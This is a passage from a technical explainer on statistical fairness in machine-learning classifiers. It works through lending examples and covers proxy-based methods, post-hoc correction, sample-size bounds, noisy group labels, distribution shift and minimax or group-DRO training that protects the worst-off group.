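Many researchers therefore train with the attribute but produce a classifier that does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods "disparate learning processes" in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* and argue that they defeat their own purpose. If other features are correlated with the attribute, the classifier treats groups differently through those features. If the features only partly reveal group membership, it also discriminates between members of the same group.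 Lipton and colleagues add that the trade-off between accuracy and parity is generally worse than when the attribute is used openly, as the argument about optimal rules also implies.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes an example from admissions to graduate study in computing. A classifier blind to sex can reach demographic parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. A measure meant to help women then benefits men in the first field and penalises women in the second. The paper also objects that this rewards women for staying out of the fields where they are already rare.

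The optimal rule without the attribute has this property. At the earlier price, a member of Group B whose features suggest a 95% chance of belonging to Group A needs a 53% chance of repaying to be approved, while a member of Group A whose features suggest a 20% chance of belonging to Group A needs 38%. If the lender instead sets a threshold openly for each group, it never refuses someone while approving a less creditworthy member of the same group.

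This is a strong argument against enforcing demographic parity through proxies, but not against every constraint applied in training. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the constraint makes the classifier drop the sensitive attribute and rely on a feature that treats both groups alike, so nobody gains by resembling the other group.

The usual statistics cannot distinguish a harmless correction from an objectionable one. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations. In one, the most accurate score adds a bonus for belonging to a group to an otherwise neutral measure, such as a driving record, and equalized odds ends this profiling by removing the bonus. In the other, wealth alone determines who repays, and equalized odds introduces different treatment by subtracting an amount from the score of everyone in the wealthier group. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the label, the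 group and the scores before and after correction have the same joint distribution in both situations. Telling the situations apart requires knowing what the features mean and how they came to be related to the label.

If the law allows open use of the attribute, group thresholds seem the better choice for a lender with good scores. They are more accurate for the same gap between groups, and anyone can see what they do. Where the law forbids such thresholds, a constraint during training may be the best option, but the lender should check who gains and loses within each group as well as between groups.

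### Correction without the attribute

Correction after training no longer has to use the attribute for new applicants. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, train a second model to estimate each person's group from the other features. For demographic parity, they then compute

bias score = (how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap) ÷ (confidence in the decision)

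and reverse the decisions with the highest scores. Confidence here is the probability that the decision is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Reversing a decision that is 55% likely to be right therefore costs an eighth as much accuracy as reversing one that is 90% likely to be right, so most of the changes fall on borderline cases.

Equalized odds needs two bias scores, one for each label, and a rule that weighs them together. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, tightening the tolerance from 15 points to 1 point restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed, so no single number can rank decisions by how biased they are under equalized odds. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the method matched or outperformed the training-time methods that Chen and colleagues compared it with.

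*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) extends correction after training to any number of classes and to any limits that are linear in the probabilities of the answers. The method uses an existing model's probability estimates to compute the expected loss of each possible answer for each person. It then adds penalties for the gaps, as the Lagrangian training methods do, but without retraining the model. The final classifier chooses its answer at random, favouring answers with a low total of expected loss plus penalties. The same procedure can limit how often a model gives no answer, or how many decisions change when a new model replaces an old one.

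Chzhen and colleagues prove limits on the extra risk and the remaining gaps for a finite sample, but these limits depend on the accuracy of the estimates used. If the lender knows an applicant's group, it can calculate from the group sizes how much an approval changes the gap in selection rates. Without the attribute, the lender has to estimate each applicant's chance of belonging to each group, and errors in those estimates can leave a gap even when the correction appears to have closed it. Lipton and colleagues' criticism also applies to this method, because it calculates how likely each applicant is to belong to a protected group before deciding whether to approve them, which is a more open use of proxies than constrained training.

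## Whether a gap closed in training stays closed on new data

A developer can measure a gap only on the people in the data, but the classifier will mostly be used on other people. Suppose the 1,200 loan applicants in the earlier example are a random sample from a large population. The gap in true positive rates among them is 20 percentage points, but the gap in the population could plausibly be between 11 and 29 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Group B, which contains only 100 people who would repay.

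A sample gap of zero is just as uncertain. If the lender's rule approves 85% of all repayers in one group and 75% in another, about one in thirteen samples of 100 repayers from the first group and 50 from the second will show no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. If the rule approves 80% in both groups, about a third of such samples will show a gap of 7 percentage points or more. Requiring a zero gap on the sample can therefore accept an unfair classifier and reject a fair one.

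### How many cases a test needs

Woodworth and colleagues give a simple test for whether a classifier violates equalized odds. The tester measures the gaps in true and false positive rates on a sample, takes the larger, and flags the classifier if this exceeds α/2, where α is the gap worth detecting. The test is right with probability above 1 − δ, both for a classifier with no gap and for one with a gap of at least α, if the number of cases n satisfies

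n > 16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × P)

where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label, such as repayers in Group B. The guarantee does not cover gaps between zero and α.

To detect a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence when the rarest combination is 5% of people, the formula gives a sample size of 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05), or about 207,000 cases. That is more than four times the size of the Adult dataset, and about 10,300 of them would belong to the rarest combination.

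This many cases are enough, but far fewer would usually do. Suppose repayers and defaulters in Group B each make up 5% of the population, and those in Group A 45% each. A standard normal approximation gives about 11,000 cases for the same reliability, even if all the rates are near 50%, where chance variation is largest. The bound is about 18 times higher because its proof uses loose estimates at several steps. The proof assumes that each combination may contain only half as many people as expected, and that the rate in a large group varies as much as the rate in a small one.

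The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of cases scales, and the normal approximation gives the same scaling. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases, and halving the share of the rarest combination doubles the number needed.

### Why training makes the sample gap misleading

The test assumes that someone chose the classifier before looking at the sample, but training searches a family of classifiers for one that looks accurate and fair on that same sample.

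Woodworth and colleagues construct a population in which a gap closed in training reopens on new data. A lender must base its decisions on a single yes-or-no feature. One feature is fair but often wrong, and many others are nearly always right but unfair. In a version with invented numbers, the fair feature is wrong for 10% of people in both groups. Each unfair feature is wrong only for a random 10% of the repayers in a small group. The training sample contains 1,000 people, including 50 repayers from the small group.

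A typical unfair feature misses about five of the 50, and the chance that it misses none is only 0.5%. But with 1,000 such features, the chance that at least one misses none is over 99%. That feature makes no mistakes on the sample, so its sample gap is zero and no parity constraint can exclude it. Constrained training selects it, and the gap in the population is 10 points.

The general theorem says that, for some population and some family F of classifiers, constrained training has at least an even chance of choosing a classifier whose gap is at least

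3 × log((|F| − 1)/5) / (4nP)

where |F| is the number of classifiers in the family. With 1,001 classifiers, 1,000 cases and P = 0.05, this is about 8 points. With 10,000 cases it is 0.8 points.

Woodworth and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap that constrained training leaves. It is the tolerance used in training plus a constant times

√((V + log(1/δ)) / (nP))

where V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how rich the family is. It is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. They suggest that the lower limit confirms the form of the upper one, but it does so only in part. Both limits grow with the richness of the family, but ten times as much data divides the lower limit by ten and this part of the upper limit by only about three. The theorem therefore leaves open whether gaps shrink as slowly as the upper limit allows.

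### The two-step procedure

Their remedy is to split the data in half. On the first half, the developer finds the most accurate classifier whose sample gap is within a small tolerance. On the second half, the developer corrects this classifier after training, using the four approval probabilities described in the previous section. The remaining gap is then at most a constant times

√(log(1/δ) / (nP))

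The richness of the family no longer appears in the bound. The second step chooses only four numbers, so it can fit few chance patterns, and the second half of the data wasn't used to choose the classifier. In the example, a classifier using the lucky feature would miss about a tenth of the small group's repayers in the second half, and the correction would adjust for that gap.

This procedure needs as many cases to guarantee a small gap as the test needs to detect one, up to a constant. A rich family still reduces accuracy, since the limit on the extra errors includes V. Correcting a classifier with a gap of α raises its error rate by at most α, so the first step is also necessary: the second is sure to add few errors only if the first has already made the gap small.

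As more borrowers repay or default, a lender can repeat the correction without retraining the model. A lender that cannot use the sensitive attribute or make random decisions has to skip the correction, but it should still set aside data to measure the finished classifier's gap. The test's formula applies to that measurement because the lender fixed the classifier before measuring the gap.

### What a gap and a maximum each need from the data

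Minimax training faces a similar problem, because it relies on each group's risk in the sample. Diana and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the difference between a group's sample risk and its true risk is at most a constant times

√((log(1/δ) + V × log nₖ) / nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of sampled people in group k. This holds for every classifier in the family at once, so it remains valid after training. The error in the largest group risk is no greater than the largest of these errors, which usually means the error for the smallest group. Adding more groups of the same size matters little, because the number of groups enters only through a logarithm.

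The sample of 1,200 loan applicants shows how the requirements differ. The margins below are for 95% confidence and treat the classifier as fixed.

| Quantity | Value in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst-off group | 20% | 5.5 points |
| Gap in group risk | 7 points | 5.9 points |
| Gap in selection rate | 29 points | 7.4 points |
| Gap in true positive rate | 20 points | 9.3 points |

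A gap combines the sampling errors of two groups, but Group A is so large that it adds little error. Comparing true positive rates increases the error more, because only the half of Group B who would repay are counted in that group's rate. The highest group risk therefore has slightly less sampling error than a gap in the same measure, and the difference is larger for gaps in rates that depend on the label.

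When there are many small groups, sampling noise alone can produce large gaps in the training data. Suppose 20 groups of 100 people all have a true risk of 15%. In a typical sample, the highest group risk will be about 22% and the largest gap between two groups about 13 points. A parity constraint would make the classifier correct differences that do not exist. A minimax method would also be misled, because it would concentrate on the groups whose measured risk was high by chance.

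### The best possible rates under a limit on selection rates

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, ask how quickly any method can learn the most accurate classifier within a tolerance on the gap in selection rates. ("Minimax" here refers to the best guarantee against the least favourable population, not to the worst-off group.)

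The ordinary measure of success, extra errors compared with the best permitted classifier, can be negative here, because a classifier that exceeds the tolerance may be more accurate than any classifier within it. Zeng and colleagues therefore use

extra errors + t × (gap − tolerance)

where t is the price on the gap that determines the best group thresholds. This cancels the benefit of exceeding the tolerance. When the limit affects the best classifier, they prove that no method can make this measure shrink faster, in the worst case, than

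n^(−(γ + 1)β/(2β + d)) + n^(−(γ + 1)/(2γ))

Here d is the number of features, β describes how smoothly the chance of a positive label varies with them, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the thresholds. The first term comes from estimating each person's chance of a positive label, which ordinary classification also requires. The second comes from estimating the group thresholds.

The second term is larger only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). With three features and β = 1, that means γ above 2.5, whereas γ is 1 when people are spread evenly around the thresholds. If very few people are near a threshold, moving it hardly changes the selection rate, so it is hard to tell from the data where the threshold belongs. In more ordinary cases, the parity limit lowers the best achievable accuracy but does not slow learning.

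Their own method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, achieves these rates. Its gap on new data can exceed the tolerance by an amount proportional to 1/√n. They simulated it with two equal groups, two features and a tolerance of zero, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The best classifier in this simulation selects half of each group. If a method made the selection rates exactly equal on the training data, chance alone would still leave a gap in the population of about 0.8/√n on average. The table includes this value for comparison.

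| Training cases | Average gap on new data | 0.8/√n | Extra errors, adjusted for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 points | 8.0 points | 0.041 |
| 800 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.010 |
| 3,200 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.004 |
| 12,800 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

On the Adult dataset, Zeng and colleagues' method left an average gap of 0.8 points on test data at a tolerance of zero, and 9.6 points at a tolerance of 10. Two methods that act during training, an adversary and a penalty on a smoothed gap, left 5.5 and 3.9 points at their strictest settings. Zeng and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to such methods controlling the gap only indirectly, through a weight, so sampling error is probably not the main reason for them. Zeng and colleagues' own method used only three features and was about 79% accurate, well below an ordinary logistic regression on the full data.

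### A small overall loss can hide a larger shift between groups

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what sampling error does to each group's risk. Their main results are for linear regression with two groups that must share one model. The developer chooses a weight for each group's risk and wants the model with the lowest weighted risk.

An invented example with one adjustable number illustrates the main result. Group A's risk is lowest when the number is 0, and Group B's when it is 2. Each group's risk exceeds its minimum by the square of the distance from its best value. If the groups are weighted equally, the best compromise is 1, where both have an excess risk of 1. Suppose sampling error leads the developer to choose 1.1 instead.

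| | At 1 | At 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk in Group A | 1 | 1.21 |
| Excess risk in Group B | 1 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 1.01 |

The average risk rises by only 0.01, because its curve is flat at the compromise, where the average is lowest. Each group's own curve slopes there, so Group A's risk rises by 0.21 and Group B's falls by 0.19. The gap grows from 0 to 0.40, and the largest group risk rises from 1 to 1.21.

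The increase in weighted risk is generally proportional to 1/n, while the shift between groups is typically proportional to 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore cuts the increase to a quarter but the shift only to a half. A developer who monitors overall accuracy could conclude that the sample is large enough while the division of errors between the groups still depends largely on chance. Fallah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the features and with enough data, each group has a nearly even chance of ending up with a lower risk than the developer intended.

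Sampling error does not necessarily raise average risk more for the group with fewer cases. In a simulation with 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, where both groups' features were equally spread, it raised their average risk by about the same amount. When each group had 30 people but one had features 2.5 times as spread out, that group's risk rose more. Both groups use the same model, so data from either one improves it for both, but a given error in the model raises risk more for the group whose features vary more.

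This affects how a developer should divide a limited data-collection budget between groups. If the developer already knows how the features vary within each group, more of the budget should go to the group with the greater weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. In one simulation, this rule gave one group 73% of the cases, and the best share was about 71%. If the developer must also learn how the features vary and the groups need very different models, the best split is closer to equal.

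The frontier in the title is the set of models for which improving either group's risk or the gap in risk would worsen at least one of the other two. Fallah and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error that holds for every choice of weights at once, so a developer can compare the fitted models before choosing the weights without losing the guarantee. The error shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so a shortage of data in either group limits the accuracy of the whole frontier. In an extension to models such as logistic regression, they find the same shift between groups, but only as a large-sample approximation.

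### Wrong or missing group labels

More data reduces sampling error, but it does not correct records that put people in the wrong group. The harm from these records depends on which people are misplaced.

Suppose two groups are the same size, a lender approves 70% of one and 50% of the other, and 20% of each group's records, chosen at random, list the wrong group. The recorded approval rates are then 66% and 54%, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 12. If the lender reduces the recorded gap to 5 points, the true gap is still about 8. But if the recorded gap is exactly zero, the true gap is also zero, because random errors of this kind shrink a gap without removing it.

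Errors in recorded group membership are worse when they are related to the decision. Suppose each group has 500 members, and the records list 50 approved members of Group A as belonging to Group B, and 50 refused members of Group B as belonging to Group A.

| | Approved, by recorded group | Approved, by true group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Group B | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 |

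The recorded gap is zero, but the true gap is 20 points. Such errors could occur if, for example, a lender guesses race from surname and neighbourhood, and neighbourhood also influences its decisions.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a constraint holds for the recorded groups, it can fail for a true group by at most the total variation distance between the recorded and true group's distributions. This distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When the recorded groups have the right sizes, it is at most the share of the group's members whom the records misplace. In the table, the records misplace 10% of each group and each group's selection rate is wrong by 10 points, so no smaller limit would hold in general.

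Two methods train classifiers to satisfy fairness constraints when the recorded groups may differ from the true ones. One requires the constraint to hold for every possible group within a chosen distance of the recorded one. The other uses additional data to estimate how recorded and true groups are related, and enforces the constraint only for the possible groups that fit these estimates. In two case studies, both methods better satisfied the constraints for the true groups than ordinary constrained training on the recorded groups did.

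Missing group labels do less harm when they are missing at random than when people choose whether to disclose their group. Losing 90% of labels at random leaves a tenth of the sample, which makes the sampling error of a gap about three times as large. But suppose a fifth of a group chooses not to disclose, and the lender approves 60% of those who do. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

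### A changed population

A gap can also reopen when the classifier is used on a different population or the original population changes. Suppose a lender approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, whatever their group. If half of each group is salaried, both selection rates are 60%. In a new region where half of Group A but only a quarter of Group B is salaried, Group B's rate falls to 50% under the same rule. This creates a 10-point gap that no amount of data from the first region would have revealed.

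If the new region differs from the old one only in the share of each group who would repay, and each group's repayers and defaulters otherwise resemble those in the old region, the true and false positive rates stay the same, so equalized odds still holds. Selection rates and group risks do not stay the same, because both depend on the share of people who would repay.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn's *Dr. FERMI* aims to keep gaps between groups small when new data differ from the training data. It penalises the largest dependence between decisions and groups that could arise in any population within a chosen distance of the training data, rather than the dependence in the training data itself. The developer must choose this distance, but doesn't need data from the new population or a causal model of how it differs.

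That choice is difficult because protecting against large changes leaves few useful classifiers. Suppose a lender wants the gap in selection rates to stay within 5 points and expects each group's rate to move by up to 2 points. The gap could then grow by 4 points, so it must be at most 1 point on the original population. If each rate could move by 3 points, even a gap of zero would not be enough. The lender would need a rule whose selection rates hardly change when the applicants do, and the surest way to get one is to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

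## Minimising the risk of the worst-off group

Minimax training looks for the classifier whose largest group risk is as small as possible:

minimise over f in F:  max over k of Rₖ(f)

where Rₖ(f) is the risk of group k under classifier f. This also protects a lender against one kind of changed population. If the share of applicants from each group changes but the members of each group stay alike, the overall risk is still a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst possible mixture of groups therefore consists of a single group, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out.

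### Risk vectors and efficient classifiers

Suppose Group A makes up 80% of applicants and Group B 20%, and the lender has three classifiers to choose from.

| | Risk in A | Risk in B | Overall risk | Largest group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| Classifier 2 | 14% | 20% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Classifier 3 | 25% | 15% | 23% | 25% |

Ordinary training chooses Classifier 1 and minimax training chooses Classifier 2. A lender who accepts randomised classifiers can reduce the worst-off group's risk slightly further by using Classifier 3 for a random 37.5% of decisions and Classifier 2 for the rest. Both groups then have a risk of 18.1%.

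A classifier's risk vector lists its risk for each group, such as (10%, 30%). The risk vectors of all available classifiers form the achievable set. A classifier is Pareto efficient if no other available classifier lowers some group's risk without raising another's. All three classifiers in the table are efficient. A classifier with risks of 14% and 25% would not be, because Classifier 2 is as good for Group A and better for Group B.

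Minimising the largest risk does not guarantee efficiency. Suppose Group B's labels are so noisy that its risk cannot fall below 20%. A classifier with risks of 14% for Group A and 20% for Group B achieves the minimum, but so does one with risks of 18% and 20%, which is worse for Group A and no better for Group B. Martinez and colleagues therefore minimise the largest risk among efficient classifiers only. Diana and colleagues later proposed a stricter rule, which minimises the largest risk, then the second largest, and so on.

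### Finding efficient classifiers with weighted sums

A developer can look for efficient classifiers by giving each group a positive weight μₖ and minimising

Σ μₖ Rₖ(f)

A classifier that minimises the weighted sum of group risks is efficient, because lowering one group's risk without raising another's would reduce the sum. This argument fails if a weight is zero, since the sum then ignores that group. For this reason, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) keep every weight above a small minimum in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*.

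As with a fixed penalty weight, this method can miss some solutions unless the efficient boundary of the achievable set is convex. On a graph with one group's risk on each axis, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it touches only the edge of the set. Changing the weights tilts the line. If the boundary is convex, the line can touch every efficient point, but if the boundary has a dent, the line skips the points inside it. If Classifier 2 had risks of 20% and 24%, for example, it would still be efficient and have the lowest worst-group risk, but at every pair of weights either Classifier 1 or Classifier 3 would have a lower weighted sum.

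Martinez and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach every efficient classifier if the loss is convex in the predictions and the average of any two available classifiers is also available. They argue that neural networks approximately meet the second condition, but logistic regression does not, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) cover this case in *Maximin Relative Improvement* by proving that convexity in the model's parameters is enough, under mild technical conditions. The achievable set can then be non-convex, but taking its convex hull adds no efficient points.

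For log loss or squared error, Martinez and colleagues also derive the best prediction for a person with features x, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model:

h(x) = Σ μₖ p(x | k) qₖ(x) / Σ μₖ p(x | k)

Here p(x | k) measures how common these features are in group k, and qₖ(x) is the chance that a member of group k with these features will repay. Suppose the features are equally common in both groups, and the chance of repaying is 80% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a prediction of 72%, while equal weights give 60%. The weights don't affect the prediction if the features reveal the person's group, or if the chance of repaying is the same in both groups. In either case, a single classifier is best for every group.

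### Two rounds of reweighting

Diana and colleagues find the weights by treating training as a game between a learner and a regulator. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, starts with each group's weight λₖ equal to its share of the population. In each round:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the smallest weighted sum of group risks.
2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × Rₖ), where η is the step size and Rₖ is that classifier's risk in group k.

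The table applies this to the original three classifiers. The step size is 4, larger than usual, so that the weights change noticeably. The weights shown are scaled to add up to one, since only their proportions matter.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weighted risk of Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 14.0% | 15.2% | 23.0% | Classifier 1 |
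| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 17.1% | 16.1% | 21.4% | Classifier 2 |

After the first round, the regulator multiplies Group A's weight by exp(0.4) = 1.49 and Group B's by exp(1.2) = 3.32. After the second, it multiplies them by exp(0.56) = 1.75 and exp(0.8) = 2.23, which changes the weights to 0.59 and 0.41. Group B's weight keeps growing until it passes 0.69, when the learner switches to Classifier 3. Group A then has the larger risk and regains weight.

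The final classifier is again a random mixture of the models from all rounds. With small steps and many rounds, it approaches the mixture with a risk of 18.1% in both groups. No mixture has a lower worst-group risk. When the two groups' risks are weighted by 0.3125 and 0.6875, Classifiers 2 and 3 both average 18.1% and Classifier 1 averages more, so every mixture averages at least 18.1%. A mixture's worst-group risk is at least as large as this average.

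Diana and colleagues prove that the largest risk is within e of the best possible after

(ln K) / (2e²)

rounds, where K is the number of groups and losses lie between 0 and 1. For two groups and e = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. With 32 groups, it is only five times as many. The standard theorem behind this figure assumes equal starting weights, however. If the weights start at the group shares, the same argument requires replacing K with 1 divided by the smallest share, so a group of 1% raises the figure for two groups to about 23,000. Like the guarantee for the exponentiated-gradient algorithm, this one also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier every time.

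### APStar

APStar, the earlier algorithm by Martinez and colleagues, also alternates between training and reweighting, but it keeps the single model with the lowest worst-group risk so far. After each round, it moves part of the total weight to the groups whose current risk is at or above that value, dividing it equally among them.

Suppose the lender starts with weights of 0.8 on Group A and 0.2 on Group B, which select Classifier 1. Group B has the larger risk, so the first move shifts half of Group A's weight to Group B, making the weights 0.4 and 0.6. These select Classifier 2, which lowers the record from 30% to 20%. Another shift towards Group B may select Classifier 3, whose risk of 25% in Group A is above the record, so the next shift favours Group A. The shifts shrink as rounds pass without a new record. APStar returns Classifier 2, with a largest risk of 20%, while MinimaxFair's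 random mixture approaches 18.1%. If averages of classifiers are also available, as the theory behind APStar assumes, and the loss is convex, a single model can do at least as well as the mixture.

In simulations by Martinez and colleagues, APStar was much faster than trying weights at random or using an earlier multiplicative method. APStar has two versions. One estimates the distributions that produced the data and inserts them in the formula for h(x), and the other trains a model directly on the weighted loss. Diana and colleagues object that APStar relies on knowing those distributions, but this is true only of the first version.

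### A cap on every group's risk

Pursuing the smallest possible maximum can be expensive. In the example, going from Classifier 2 to the minimax mixture lowers Group B's risk by 1.9 points but raises Group A's by 4.1, which raises overall risk from 15.2% to 18.1%. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair lets the developer choose a cap c and solves

minimise over f:  R(f)  subject to  Rₖ(f) ≤ c for every group k

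where R(f) is the overall risk. A cap of 20% selects Classifier 2. A cap of 25% selects an even mixture of Classifiers 1 and 2, with an overall risk of 14.6%.

The regulator now adds an extra weight λₖ to each group's share pₖ. After each round it changes λₖ by η × (Rₖ − c), without letting it fall below zero. With a cap c of 20% and a step size η of 1, Group B's extra weight is 0.1 after one round and 0.2 after two. The learner then switches to Classifier 2, and the weights stop changing. The total weight pₖ + λₖ is never negative, unlike the weights under an equal-risk constraint.

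The proven limit on the number of rounds is far worse than for MinimaxFair:

(1/(4e²)) × (1/e² + 2K)²

For two groups and e = 0.1, this is 270,400 rounds, compared with 35 for MinimaxFair. The proof allows for very large extra weights, and the worked example shows that an easy problem can settle in a few rounds.

The cap is also needed when minimising the worst group's false positive rate, because a lender can reduce that rate to zero by refusing everyone. Diana and colleagues avoid this by minimising overall error while capping each group's false positive rate. With a cap of 15%, the lender with 1,200 applicants would have to lower Group A's rate from 20% but could leave Group B's at 10%.

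### Group distributionally robust optimisation and its successors

Researchers working on image and language models developed the same objective, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* under the name group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. An ordinary network learns to rely on the background and does badly on the exceptions.

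Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO alone did not solve this problem for large networks, which can fit their training data perfectly. When they do, every group's training loss is near zero, so the objective has no worst-off group to improve, and the errors appear only on new data. With stronger regularisation or early stopping, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

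Group DRO also needs a group label for every training case, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. Later methods mostly try to do without these labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, using a smaller set with equal numbers from each group.

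Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, explain why a first model's mistakes can stand in for group labels. If 95% of birds have the usual background and the first model follows the background 98% of the time, about 72% of its mistakes are on birds with the unusual background. They also collected worst-group accuracies from earlier papers, including results on the CelebA photographs.

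| Method | Cases that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| JTT | Validation only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation only | 92.1% | 86.9% |

These figures come from separate papers, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop for JTT on CelebA is large enough to suggest that knowing the groups still helps.

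Small groups remain a problem. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust* (2026) describes a set of lung scans with only five training examples of women with squamous cell carcinoma. On small datasets, large update steps can put nearly all the weight on one difficult group, so the method adds a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal. The objective is also used for groups that are not demographic. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty when training language models.

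When several hospitals train a common model without sharing patient records, they can minimise the risk of the worst-off hospital or of the worst-off patient group. Protecting the worst-off hospital does not necessarily protect the worst-off group. If every hospital has the same mixture of patients, all hospitals have the same expected risk, and minimising the worst hospital's risk is the same as ordinary training. Papadaki and colleagues instead combine the group risks that the hospitals report and set one weight for each group across all hospitals.

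### From the average to the maximum

The average and the maximum are the two ends of a range. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, study objectives of the form

average group risk + λ × (spread of the group risks)

With two groups of equal size and the standard deviation as the measure of spread, this becomes

(R_A + R_B)/2 + (λ/2) × |R_A − R_B|

which is an ordinary gap penalty. When λ is 1, it equals the larger risk. For risks of 10% and 30%, for example, the average is 20% and half the gap is 10 points, which add up to 30%. For two equal groups, minimax training is therefore the same as penalising the gap with this particular weight.

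With a larger weight, levelling down improves the objective. When λ is 2 and two groups have risks of 10% and 30%, raising the lower risk to 30% reduces the objective from 40% to 30%. Williamson and Menon exclude such objectives with seven axioms. The monotonicity axiom requires that raising a group's risk never improves the objective. The convexity axiom, together with monotonicity, keeps the training problem convex when the loss is convex. They say that the standard deviation violates the convexity axiom, but a standard deviation is convex, and the example shows that monotonicity fails instead.

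Their main example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It averages the risks of the worst-off share 1 − α of the population, where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1. For three groups of equal size with risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, it gives:

| α | Groups included | Value | Amount above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1/3 | Worst two | 0.25 | 0.05 |
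| 1/2 | Worst one and half of the next | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 2/3 or more | Worst one | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the best-off group's risk rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the largest gap would halve, but none of these values would fall.

Sorting the groups during training is unnecessary, because CVaR is also the minimum over a threshold ρ of

ρ + (1/(1 − α)) × average of max(0, Rₖ − ρ)

When α is 1/3 and ρ is 0.20, only the worst group exceeds the threshold. The average excess is 0.10/3, so the value is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.033 = 0.25, as in the table. A developer can therefore train the classifier and ρ together. (One formula in the paper averages the worst nα of n groups, but the definition requires n(1 − α).)

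CVaR can also be described using group weights like MinimaxFair's. It is the largest weighted average of the group risks in which no group's weight exceeds its population share divided by 1 − α. When α is 1/3, each of the three groups can have a weight of at most 1/2, so the worst case puts 1/2 on each of the two worst groups. Minimax training has no such cap. If shares reflect actual group sizes, a group that makes up 1% of the population can have a weight of at most 10% when α is 0.9, so CVaR gives it little protection. The version that Williamson and Menon use for training data gives every group an equal share instead.

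They varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The gap in true positive rates narrowed and accuracy fell, at a rate they call reasonable compared with the mean-score constraint of Donini and colleagues. With only two groups and equal shares, every α from 0.5 upwards gives the larger of the two groups' risks, so this test provides little evidence about the intermediate objectives.

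### An extension to many classes and groups

Dentcheva and Tian (August 2026) extend the idea by applying it twice in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*. They first compute a risk measure within each group, which can give extra weight to the people the classifier misjudges most badly, and then combine the results across groups with a second risk measure. The method can therefore respond to bad treatment of individuals that a group's average would hide.

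One way to combine group risks is to take their average and add κ times the average amount by which they exceed it, counting groups below the average as zero. In the three-group example, only the worst group exceeds the average, by 0.10, so the objective is 0.20 + 0.10/3 ≈ 0.233 when κ is 1. Dentcheva and Tian rewrite this as a penalty on the gap between every pair of groups. The two versions agree for two groups if each pair counts once, but the pairwise version gives 0.244 for these three groups. As long as κ is at most 1, both versions penalise gaps without rewarding an increase in any group's risk.

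### Groups that are harder to predict

Minimax training compares raw risks, although some groups may be harder to predict than others. One alternative is minimax regret, which minimises the largest difference between a group's risk and the lowest risk that any available model could achieve for that group. Han and colleagues object that differences in risk may not be comparable either. They propose maximising the smallest relative improvement:

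(baseline risk − actual risk) / (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk)

where the baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the mean for everybody.

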